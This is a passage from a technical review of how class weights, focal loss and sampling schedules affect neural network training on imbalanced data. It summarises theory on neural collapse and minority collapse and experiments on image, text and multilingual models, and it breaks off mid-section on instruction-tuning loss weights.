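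Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested the prediction on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, with imbalance ratios up to 100. They trained the networks without class weights for 350 passes through three image datasets. Throughout training, the networks moved toward the asymmetric arrangement and stayed closer to it than to the symmetric one. Convergence was slower at higher imbalance ratios, and the features, which matter most here, matched the predicted arrangement less closely than the classifier vectors did.

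### Losses that change the final arrangement

Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*, asked which changes to cross-entropy do have a lasting effect on the arrangement. They compared class weights, additive logit adjustment and two ways of multiplying the logits. The simpler multiplicative loss, for an example of class y, is

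L = log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−δ_y (θ_y − θ_c) · h))

With two classes, this is the multiplicative loss that Kini and colleagues had analysed for linear classifiers. Behnia and colleagues proved that, in the unconstrained features model, the factors δ_y change the effective imbalance ratio. The classifier vectors end up where ordinary cross-entropy would put them if the ratio were

R (δ_small / δ_large)²

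When R = 10, the effective ratio is 1 if the factor for the large classes is √10 (about 3.16) times the factor for the small ones. All the angles then match the symmetric pattern, for both features and classifier vectors, and only the lengths of the features still differ between large and small classes.

The second multiplicative loss applies each factor to a class's own logit instead of to the examples of that class. It does not restore full symmetry, but it is less sensitive to poorly chosen factors. As R grows to infinity, the simpler loss keeps the classifier vectors of both the small and the large classes apart at only one setting, while the second loss does so over a wide range of settings.

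Behnia and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five large and five small classes and an imbalance ratio of 10. For unweighted cross-entropy, the squared length of a large class's classifier vector should in theory be 2.67 times that of a small class, and they report a ratio of about 2.8 for the trained network. Increasing the class weights, up to full inverse-frequency weights, reduced this ratio only slightly, and additive constants had almost no effect. Both multiplicative losses moved the ratio over a wide range, including to 1. A six-layer network trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way.

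These measurements agree with the theory that class weights fade, but they cover only the lengths of classifier vectors. Behnia and colleagues also compared the features with the theory for the two multiplicative losses. For the simpler loss, the theory predicted the features more accurately than it predicted the classifier vectors. For the other loss, the reverse was true. With both losses, the predicted arrangement was harder to reach in training when the factors for large and small classes were far apart.

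### How a limit on size brings the weights back

Developers usually train with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters. Fang and colleagues represented it with a version of the unconstrained features model that limits the average squared length of the classifier vectors and of the features. This bounds the logits and keeps the loss above zero, so the argument that class weights become negligible relative to ever-growing logits no longer applies.

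With such a limit on vector length, severe imbalance can lead to what Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. As the imbalance ratio rises, the classifier vectors of the small classes move closer together, and above a threshold they coincide. This happens because the small classes contribute so little to the average loss that using the limited length to separate the large classes reduces the loss more. For any given input, the model then gives all the small classes the same probability, so it cannot tell one rare disease from another.

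Once the small classes share a classifier vector, their features must merge too, because the best position for an example is the same whichever small class it belongs to. Refitting the final layer would then be useless, because the features no longer contain the information that separates these classes. A real network, however, computes its features from different images, so some differences between the classes could survive.

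Fang and colleagues found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically, and proved the collapse only in the limit of infinite R. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hong and Ling later derived the exact threshold. The threshold is lower when the limits on length are tighter, which corresponds to stronger weight decay. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that, for any imbalance ratio, a small enough penalty prevents the collapse. Minority collapse also cannot occur in a network that classifies every training example correctly.

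In experiments, the collapse can require extreme imbalance. Fang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When they trained a ResNet-18 on seven large classes and three small ones, the classifier vectors of the small classes coincided at an imbalance ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, where each small class had one image, and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, where each had two.

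Repeating the examples of the small classes, which is equivalent to weighting them, counteracts the collapse. Fang and colleagues proved that using each such example w times in training makes their model behave as if each small class had w times as many examples. When w equals R, the angles between all the classifier vectors are equal again. By contrast, copying an example does not move the boundary when the data are separable and there is no limit on size.

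They tested repeating the small classes' examples on Fashion-MNIST at an imbalance ratio of 1,000, with repetition rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The angles between the small classes' classifier vectors widened as the rate increased. Test accuracy on the small classes improved in all six combinations of network and class split, by between 2.6 and 36.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 20.3 to 57.2 percent, was in a VGG-11 network with five large classes. These figures use the rate with the highest test accuracy in each case, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. The most accurate classifier was never the one trained at a rate of 1,000, which should restore the symmetric arrangement.

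Li and colleagues proved a stronger result for inverse-frequency weights. They hold every feature vector and classifier vector at length 1 and multiply the logits by a fixed constant. The lowest loss then occurs exactly at the symmetric pattern, whatever the class sizes, as long as every class has at least one example and there are at least K − 1 features. The theorem does not establish that training reaches this minimum.

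Whether inverse-frequency weights make the classes interchangeable depends on how the size of the features is limited. Li and colleagues fix the length of every feature vector, and Fang and colleagues average over the examples in each class before summing over classes, so class size doesn't affect how much a class's features count toward the limit. Inverse-frequency weights then make the classes interchangeable by equalizing their total weights. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use a penalty that adds up every example's features, so a large class still contributes more than a small one and inverse-frequency weights alone are not enough. Li and colleagues report that Wang, Tong and colleagues derived a formula for the weights that do produce neural collapse under a penalty on size.

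The experiments fit this account. Behnia and colleagues found that class weights had little effect when they trained with a weight decay of 0.00001 and an imbalance ratio of 10. Fang and colleagues found that repetition had a clear effect when they trained with a weight decay 50 times as strong and an imbalance ratio of 1,000. Neither group varied both settings while comparing weighted with unweighted training, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

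### The order of learning

Weights can also affect features temporarily, by changing how quickly the network learns to separate particular classes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* analyses this effect in the unconstrained features model with the squared loss. For K classes, the target logits for each example are those of the maximum-margin solution, which are 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for the others.

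The earlier example has two large classes with ten examples each and two small classes with one example each. Its table of targets has a row for each of the four classes and a column for each of the 22 examples. A singular value decomposition splits this table into three independent patterns, each corresponding to a distinction the model has to learn. One separates the two large classes from each other, another separates the large classes from the small ones, and the last separates the two small classes from each other.

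The singular value of a pattern measures its strength in the training data. The pattern that separates the two large classes assigns 1/√2 to each example of one and −1/√2 to each example of the other. The squares of these 20 numbers add up to 10, so the singular value is √10, or 3.16. The pattern that separates the two small classes involves only two examples, and its singular value is 1. The pattern that separates the large classes from the small ones assigns 1/2 or −1/2 to each of the 22 examples, so its singular value is √5.5, or 2.35.

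Training starts from small random values. In an idealized version of this start, each pattern develops independently of the others. If a is the strength with which the model has learned a pattern and σ is the pattern's singular value, then

da/dt = 2a(σ − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to σ, and it stops growing when it reaches σ. As the starting values get smaller, each pattern appears more abruptly, and the time at which it appears approaches 1/σ in suitable units. The model therefore learns to separate the large classes from each other at time 0.32, the large classes from the small ones at 0.43, and the small classes from each other at 1.

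Class weights multiply the rate of growth by a factor λ:

da/dt = 2λa(σ − a)

Growth still stops at a = σ, so weights don't change the end point. The analysis uses weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, so each example from a small class has 3.16 times the weight of one from a large class. With these weights, all three distinctions appear at nearly the same time.

| Distinction | Singular value | Time without weights | Time with square-root weights |
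|---|---|---|---|
| One large class from the other | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Large classes from small classes | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| One small class from the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The 0.34 is approximate because the derivation drops part of the gradient that the weights create for that distinction. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary. Without weights, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, a ratio with no upper bound. With square-root weights, it takes 1.13 times as long in this example and at most about 1.41 times as long at any imbalance ratio.

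Full inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect in this model. Without weights, the growth rate for the large classes is 3.16 times that for the small ones. Weights of 10 to 1 multiply the small classes' relative rate by 10, so the model would learn to separate them 3.16 times as fast as the large classes.

### The same order in a small image network

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* also reports an experiment with a real network and ordinary cross-entropy. The training set contained four MNIST digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. The network had three convolutional layers and 32 features, and the weighted version used full inverse-frequency weights.

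Without weights, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40 of training. It separated large from small classes by step 150, and the two small classes from each other at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. Accuracy on test images from the small classes also rose much earlier with weights, whereas without them it began to improve only after about 100 steps. A developer who stopped at step 100 would therefore get very different networks from the two losses, even if longer training would make them similar.

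The network learned the three distinctions in the order the theory predicts, but at different relative times. In the model, learning the large-against-small distinction takes 1.35 times as long as learning the first. In the network, it took 3.75 times as many steps as the first and came close to the last. The model would also predict that a network with full inverse-frequency weights learns the small classes first, but the weighted network did not clearly do so. The network was trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, which may account for some of the difference.

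The weighted network classified the small classes correctly from the start when they were the digits 0 and 1 and the large classes were 2 and 3, but it learned the small classes later when the roles were reversed. This is probably because 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, a difference that a model without inputs cannot represent. The weights sped up learning of the small classes in every configuration tested.

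Language models face a similar imbalance on a larger scale, because predicting the next word is a classification task in which rare words are the rare classes. An appendix to the same work simulates unweighted training on a synthetic table of words and contexts, and the model again learns the patterns with the largest singular values first. The simulation does not test whether weights would speed up the learning of rare words. The theorems about final arrangements are also harder to apply to language models, because they require at least K − 1 features. Massion and colleagues note that language models have prompted separate research on networks with more classes than features.

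### Limits of a model without inputs

The squared loss makes it possible to calculate learning times, but most classifiers train with cross-entropy. Garrod and colleagues compared the two losses in the unconstrained features model with balanced classes. Training follows the same course under both only while the logits are small, or if it adjusts the logits directly without a hidden layer. Otherwise, learning one pattern under cross-entropy affects how the others are learned, and training can stall for long periods before it reaches neural collapse. The squared-loss calculation should therefore be most reliable at the start of training, for predicting which distinction begins to grow first, and less reliable for predicting when the last one appears, because the logits are no longer small by then.

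A more basic limit is that free features can take any position, so distinctions between classes differ in difficulty only because of the number of examples. In a real network, the features of pneumonia depend on what the shadows in the X-rays have in common. With ten positive images, a network might learn to recognize the disease, or it might learn a mark that the hospital's scanner left on all ten. Either solution could put the ten training examples at the same point in feature space, and the two networks would then be identical in the model. Faster learning of small classes in the model could therefore correspond to faster memorization of a few images in a real network.

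For the same reason, the model can't predict test accuracy without an extra assumption about where new examples fall. Behnia and colleagues assumed that the features of test examples scatter around the class means from training, and that they scatter more widely for small classes than for large ones. They then simulated the balanced error for arrangements produced by different multiplicative factors. Stronger factors improved accuracy on the small classes and reduced it on the large ones, and the setting with the lowest error depended on how much more widely the small classes scattered. The simulation takes this scatter as given, but in a real network, class weights might reduce the scatter of a rare class by emphasizing what its examples share, or increase it by making the network memorize them.

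## Focal loss and weights that depend on the model's confidence

Focal loss, unlike class weighting, sets each example's weight from the network's current prediction, so an example counts for less as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* for networks that locate objects in photographs.

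The detector in "Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" classifies about 100,000 candidate regions in each image, and background regions can outnumber those with objects by 1,000 to 1. Most background regions are easy to recognize, so each adds little to the loss, but their total can be large. Suppose the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 100,000 background regions and 0.3 on 100 regions with objects. The cross-entropy adds up to about 1,005 for the background and 120 for the objects.

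Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the correct class rises:

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 for an example whose true class is given probability 0.9, and 0.49 for one whose true class is given 0.3. The first example's loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001, and the second's from 1.20 to 0.59. The harder example's loss is 11 times the easier one's under cross-entropy and 560 times under focal loss. In the detector, the background total drops from 1,005 to about 0.1, while the objects still contribute 59.

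### The gradient

Write p for the probability of the correct class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, and the product rule gives the derivative of focal loss as

−(1 − p)^γ / p + γ (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Dividing the second derivative by the first gives

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

For a given example, both losses depend on the network's parameters only through p. By the chain rule, focal loss therefore multiplies the example's gradient in every layer by g(p), just as a class weight multiplies it by w_y. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, derived the same ratio for the last layer.

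| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |

Focal loss halves the loss of the example with p = 0.3 but leaves its gradient almost unchanged, because raising p now lowers the loss through both the logarithm and the factor that multiplies it. When p is below about 0.3, the gradient is slightly larger than under cross-entropy.

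Under focal loss, examples that the network gets badly wrong keep their full influence, including those with wrong labels. Lin and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers. If a radiologist mislabels a healthy chest image as pneumonia, focal loss increases that image's share of the training signal.

### The focal factor and the class weight

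Developers often combine focal loss with a class weight, α for objects and 1 − α for background:

L = −α_y (1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

Unlike a class weight, the focal factor depends on how hard an example is, not on its class. Lin and colleagues tested both on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that depends on how well a detector ranks its detections. Cross-entropy scored 30.2 with equal weights and 31.1 with the best weight, α = 0.75. It scored 25.1 with α = 0.999, which is close to inverse-frequency weighting for an imbalance of 1,000 to 1. Focal loss with γ = 2 scored 34.0.

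The best α for that focal loss was 0.25, which gives background three times the weight of objects. The focal factor had already reduced the loss from easy background so much that the class weight had to favor background. When Lin and colleagues examined a trained detector, they found that increasing γ hardly changed how the loss was distributed over objects, but concentrated the background's loss on a small fraction of regions. Focal loss counteracts imbalance here because the common class consists mostly of easy examples. It would do much less if the common class were as hard as the rare one.

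Cross-entropy training failed until Lin and colleagues set the final layer's offset to about −4.6, so that the model initially gave every region a 1 percent probability of containing an object. All the scores above include this change.

### The ideal output

Take an image whose true class probabilities are q_y, and a network flexible enough to output any probabilities. The expected focal loss is −Σ_y q_y (1 − p_y)^γ log p_y. At its minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another must not help, so q_y g(p_y) / p_y must be the same for every class. It follows that

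p_y = q_y g(p_y) / Σ_k q_k g(p_k)

This is the formula for the ideal class-weighted model, with g(p_y) in place of the weight w_y. The weight now depends on the output, so the equation generally has to be solved numerically. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) proved in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* that the equation has exactly one solution for any γ and any number of classes. The solution equals the true distribution only if γ is 0 or all possible classes are equally likely.

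With two classes and γ = 2, an ideal model trained with focal loss outputs 0.07, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.5 when the true probabilities are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Focal loss pulls probabilities toward one half but never past it, so an ideal pneumonia detector trained with it and a cut-off of 0.5 makes the same decisions as one trained with unweighted cross-entropy. Focal loss alone therefore can't make a missed case count 99 times as much as a false alarm. If a developer adds a class weight, the weight first shifts the odds, and the focal factor then pulls the result toward one half.

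With more classes, Shah and colleagues found up to three ranges of probability. Focal loss lowers large probabilities, raises middling ones, and can lower very small ones further. They call this last effect over-suppression. They proved that it never happens with two classes, conjectured that it never happens with three, and found an example with four. At γ = 2 the effect is mild, and never lowers a small probability by as much as 20%. For example, if nine classes share almost all the probability equally and a tenth class has 0.0012, focal loss lowers the tenth to 0.0010.

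Focal loss never changes the order of the classes for a single image, so the most likely class stays the same. But with three or more classes, it can change how patients rank by their score for one disease. Suppose one patient has a 40 percent chance of pneumonia and a 60 percent chance of one other disease, while a second has a 42 percent chance of pneumonia and a 29 percent chance of each of two others. With γ = 2, the first patient gets a pneumonia score of 0.46 and the second only 0.38.

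Shah and colleagues also checked the formula on the simple task of telling the digit 1 from other digits. They reduced each image to one of 16 combinations of two crude brightness measures, so that many images shared the same input. A network trained with γ = 1 gave probabilities within 0.017 of those the formula predicted.

### Thresholds and how to undo the distortion

A threshold based on costs is correct only if the model outputs true probabilities. For the hospital with costs of 99 to 1, the threshold of 0.01 must rise to 0.15 for an ideal focal model with γ = 2. A developer who kept 0.01 would flag every patient whose true risk is above about three in a million.

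Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, gave a formula that recovers the true probabilities from an ideal model's outputs:

q_y = [p_y / g(p_y)] / Σ_k [p_k / g(p_k)]

The formula needs no extra data and doesn't change which class has the highest probability. With two classes, a developer can move the decision threshold instead of using the formula. With more than two classes, no single threshold on the pneumonia score can put the two patients above back in the right order, so the developer has to correct all the probabilities before applying the costs.

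The two-class correction is almost the same as multiplying the logit by a constant. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, found that the best constant reproduces the correction to within 0.001 on the probability scale. For γ = 2, this constant is about 2.7. An ideal network could therefore move from cross-entropy to focal loss by scaling down its classifier vectors and offsets, without changing the vectors' directions or any feature. With three classes, the error is larger, up to 8 percentage points at large γ.

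Real networks often don't produce the ideal output. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied their formula to ordinary networks, the probabilities improved on SVHN (photographed house numbers) but got worse on CIFAR-10. The correction helped less with larger networks or smaller training sets. A large network can fit each label with near certainty, and the formula then raises a confidence that is already too high. It is safer to fit the correction or choose the threshold on held-out data.

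### Calibration in trained networks

Mukhoti and colleagues argued that focal loss makes a network's probabilities more reliable, even though the probabilities that minimize the loss are not the true ones. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the error was 17.5 percent with cross-entropy and 5.1 percent with focal loss at γ = 3. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data, reduced these errors to 3.4 and 2.0 percent.

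One possible explanation for the advantage of focal loss is that it produces smaller logits, which make the network's mistakes less confident. Focal loss reduces the gradient on confident examples, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's parameters ended up smaller than with cross-entropy.

Later work suggests this advantage is less general. Komisarenko and Kull explain the result as two errors that roughly cancel. Focal loss makes a network underconfident on its training data, and networks tend to be overconfident on new data. How well the errors cancel depends on the dataset. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found focal loss less desirable than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets. In Mukhoti and colleagues' own results, focal loss raised the calibration error before scaling from 7.4 to 16.1 percent on a sentence-sentiment task.

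Applying temperature scaling before comparing networks removes differences in the overall size of their logits. Komisarenko and Kull compared ResNet-50 networks this way, averaging over five runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, focal loss (γ = 3) | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Calibration error, focal loss (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
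| CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 77.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 49.9% | 51.6% | 5.6% | 2.2% |

The remaining differences mean that the networks differed in more than the length of their classifier vectors. They may have learned different features, or their classifiers may have used similar features differently.

### Evidence about features

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) showed in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that focal loss and cross-entropy can have the same optimal features, apart from rotation and overall scale. They used the unconstrained features model with a penalty on the size of the variables, and assumed balanced classes and more feature dimensions than classes. Under these conditions, neural collapse is the only global minimum for both losses.

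Training is less certain to reach this minimum with focal loss. The proof that there are no bad stopping points covers only the region where every training example's correct class has a probability of at least 0.21. An untrained network with ten classes starts near 0.1, outside this region. However, gradient descent from random starting points always reached the minimum in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the model.

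They then trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes through the data, using focal loss with γ = 3, cross-entropy and two other losses. All four networks approached neural collapse, and their test accuracy was nearly the same. Some narrower or more briefly trained networks differed noticeably depending on the loss. So the choice of loss, like class weights, can matter when training stops short of the optimum.

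The theorem does not cover imbalanced data, the usual reason for choosing focal loss. For an example with a large signed logit m, focal loss is close to e^(−(γ+1)m), so it multiplies the logits of every class by the same factor. Kini and colleagues' multiplicative losses move the boundary of a linear classifier only when the factors differ between classes. On fixed, separable features, focal loss should therefore lead to the same maximum-margin boundary as cross-entropy, even when the classes are imbalanced. This leaves open how focal loss affects the features formed earlier in training.

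The object detection results suggest that the networks learned different things. Shifting an offset or shortening a classifier vector hardly changes how a detector ranks its detections, so neither can explain most of the gain in average precision from 31.1 to 34.0. The directions in the final layer, the features, or both must have changed, but average precision doesn't show which.

Mukhoti and colleagues looked for more robust features by testing CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They used the spread of the predicted probabilities to distinguish these images from CIFAR-10 images, and scored the results from 50 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A ResNet-110 scored 61.7 with cross-entropy and 96.7 with focal loss at γ = 3, and temperature scaling did not eliminate the difference. A Wide-ResNet scored 96.8 and 98.2, so changing the architecture while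 keeping cross-entropy raised the score about as much as changing the ResNet-110's loss. The test uses the final layer's outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about features.

More direct evidence comes from research on loss functions in general. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compared the hidden layers of ImageNet networks trained with different losses and found that the choice of loss affected only the later layers. The most useful experiment for focal loss would be to train matched networks on imbalanced data with and without the focal factor, keeping α fixed, then freeze their features and fit the same kind of classifier to each. None of the focal-loss studies described here did this.

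## Experiments that vary the weights and compare predictions

To test whether the effect of class weights fades in practice, a researcher can train the same network many times with different class weights and compare the predictions. Byrd and Lipton did this with ordinary image and text networks, which the theorems about linear models don't cover.

### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

Their main task was telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network nine times with each, changing only the random seed. They trained every network for 1,000 passes through the data, without weight decay.

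Early in training, the share of test images that each network classified as dogs followed the weights. The shares then drew together, and after 1,000 passes through the training data they had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened on test images from the eight CIFAR-10 classes other than cats and dogs, and on random noise, which the networks nearly always classified as cats.

Byrd and Lipton also measured agreement image by image, because two networks can label the same number of images as dogs but disagree about which ones. For each of the 17 weightings, they took a majority vote of the nine networks. On average, 82 percent of the weightings agreed on the label of a cat or dog test image. Among networks with identical class weights and different random seeds, agreement was 78 percent. On images from the other eight classes, agreement was 74 percent across weightings and 71 percent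 across seeds.

The 78 percent figure for random seeds is the baseline. Two training runs rarely produce the same network, so differently weighted networks would disagree on some images even if the weights had no effect. A strong lasting effect should cause extra disagreement, and none appeared. But the comparison is uneven, because a majority vote averages out much of the random variation between single runs, while the 78 percent figure includes all of it. That difference could hide a modest effect of the weights. For scale, two classifiers that are each right 82 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on about 70 percent of images.

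Agreement on labels is also weak evidence that two networks learned the same features. One network could recognize dogs by their snouts and another by their ears, and both could label the same images correctly. Different predictions don't prove that the features differ either, because the early differences in the share of images classified as dogs could come entirely from the offset in the final layer. Comparing how the networks ranked the images, from least to most dog-like, would have helped separate a change of offset from other changes.

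Weights might have little effect in this task even on an ideal model, because a clear photograph of a cat has almost no chance of being a dog, and the ideal formula leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5 percent of the training images in each class. This gave each cat image a 1 in 20 chance of being labeled "dog", so an ideal model with dogs weighted more than 19 to 1 would classify every image as a dog. The trained networks had enough parameters to fit the flipped labels individually, and the weights had little effect on the share of images they classified as dogs.

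### How many passes it takes

The shares of dogs began to converge only long after the networks had fit all their training images, and convergence took longer with more extreme weights.

The delay matters most for fine-tuning, where a developer briefly trains an existing model on a new task. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded here too, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they stop while the weights still affect its predictions.

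Byrd and Lipton trained networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, giving one class a different weight from the rest, and used the same weights to score accuracy. Weighted training helped at first, but the advantage wore off as training continued. Early stopping can therefore preserve a benefit of weighting as well as a bias.

### Weight decay, batch normalization and dropout

With weight decay, the share of images classified as dogs still depended on the class weights after 1,000 passes, but with dropout it did not. This matches the theory, because only weight decay stops the logits from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton consider weight decay an awkward remedy, because it makes the effect of a given class weight depend on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty.

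Some effect of the weights also remained in residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. They could not explain why, since the networks with normalization still had large logits. Image classifiers commonly use both weight decay and batch normalization, so the complete fading seen in the plain network does not reliably predict how weighting affects them.

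### Discarding examples instead

Discarding training images had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or some of the dogs, the trained networks assigned more images, including random noise and images of other things, to the larger class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Discarding images moves the boundary, as the linear theory allows, and also gives the network less to learn from, so it could affect the features as well.

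*Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) reports a similar result on satellite images, where multiplying the loss for rare labels by factors from 1.5 to 10 had no consistent effect on accuracy. But each image could have several labels, so increasing the weight on an image with a rare label also increased the weight on any common labels it had.

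### A replication in 2025

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cats and dogs experiment with seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128, three random seeds and 500 passes. The shares of images classified as dogs converged at around pass 230, to about 50 percent on cats and dogs, 30 percent on the other eight classes and almost zero on noise. Weight decay again preserved some effect of the weights, and dropout did not.

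Class weights are meant for label shift, a change in the class proportions alone. Vo simulated it by training on up to 16 times as many images of one animal as of the other and testing on equal numbers. Weighting did not correct the networks' preference for the common animal, even with weight decay. This conflicts with the result on balanced data, and Vo suggests that the varying number of training images may explain the difference.

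Class weights did help in a much simpler problem, with points in two dimensions and ten times as many examples of one class as of the other. A small network trained with weights was still better on the rare class after 10,000 passes over the training data than one trained without them.

Vo also tried covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. The task was to tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks), with different proportions of cats to dogs, or cars to trucks, in training and testing. Accuracy was about 50.3 percent for the weighted network, the unweighted network and a network trained without shift. All three did little better than guessing, so the test can't show whether weights help. Vo attributes the low accuracy to the variety within the merged classes, but animals and vehicles look so different that a fault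 in the setup seems more likely.

### Adding the weights late

If the effect of weights fades with training, it should matter when a developer applies them. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) used deferred re-weighting, which trains a network without weights for most of the run and adds inverse-frequency weights near the end. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR images for 200 passes, cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) sharply at pass 160, and added the weights only after that.

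The table gives error rates on balanced test images. In the "step" datasets, half the classes have many training images and half have few. The weights applied from the start follow the effective-number formula of Cui, Jia and colleagues.

| Dataset and imbalance ratio | No weights | Weights from the start | Weights added late |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed, 100 | 29.6% | 27.6% | 25.1% |
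| CIFAR-10, step, 100 | 36.7% | 38.1% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed, 10 | 44.3% | 42.9% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed, 100 | 61.7% | 66.0% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-100, step, 100 | 61.5% | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, long-tailed, 100 | 66.2% | 72.7% | 64.6% |

Weighting late in training did better than weighting from the start in every row, by 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points. The gap was largest where weighting from the start hurt performance most. The two schedules also used different weight formulas, but the late weights were more extreme, so the formula is unlikely to explain their advantage.

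Applying the weights late in training also helped on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of about 437,000 photographs of 8,142 species, where it reduced the error from 42.9 to 36.3 percent. Cao and colleagues also introduced a loss that demands larger margins from rarer classes. With that loss, applying the weights late reduced the error from 35.4 to 32.0 percent.

Cao and colleagues tested whether using class weights early in training had harmed the features. They took networks from just before the cut in learning rate and fitted new linear classifiers to their features, using balanced data. On CIFAR-10 with a step imbalance of 100, the features from unweighted training gave the best results, although the unweighted network's own predictions were no better than the weighted network's.

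Their explanation is that unweighted training builds better features, and that the late weights then mainly adjust the boundary, because the small learning rate keeps the parameters from moving far. They add that theory does not fully explain why the method works. The effect of late weights also has little time to fade, and the networks were trained with weight decay, which would slow the fading.

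Weighting from the start of training sometimes helps. Cao and colleagues also trained a text network on film reviews after removing 90 percent of the negative ones, and early weighting reduced its average error on the two classes from 36.8 to 23.7 percent. The effect also depends on which weights are used. Wang, Tong and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR-100 using weights designed to produce neural collapse, which raised accuracy by 6.3 to 7.1 points over plain cross-entropy. Inverse-frequency weights had mostly lowered it.

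### The opposite schedule in multilingual models

In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that it was better to emphasize rare data early when training multilingual models from scratch. They sampled each language with a probability proportional to its amount of data raised to the power 1/τ. In one experiment with four languages, the data ranged from 2,733 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English to 1 billion of Swahili. Swahili makes up about 0.03 percent of the samples when τ = 1 and about 9 percent when τ = 5.

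Starting with τ = 5 and switching to τ = 1 halfway through training gave a final loss of 2.94 on Swahili and 2.75 on English. Using τ = 1 throughout gave 4.09 and 2.67. An existing method that adds the smaller languages only towards the end gave 3.26 and 2.77.

The amount of rare data may explain the difference from the image results. In the CIFAR-100 sets with an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest classes had five images each, which a network can memorize early without learning much about the class. A billion tokens of Swahili are much harder to memorize. The language experiments also emphasized a kind of input rather than a class to predict.

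Li and colleagues also compared sampling with loss weights in translation models. Sampling a language twice as often has the same average effect on the gradient as doubling its weight, but weights make the gradient more erratic, because examples from a rare language have a large effect when they appear. The models trained with loss weights learned more slowly, though they eventually reached the same validation loss. The models trained with sampling were more prone to overfit the small language, so the two methods can produce different models if training stops early.

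### Weighting tokens in fine-tuned language models

The largest recent experiment on fine-tuned language models varied the weights of tokens instead of classes. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of prompts and good responses. Developers usually compute the loss on the response alone. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt tokens a weight λ_p and response tokens a weight λ_r:

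L = −(λ_p Σ_prompt log p + λ_r Σ_response log p) / N

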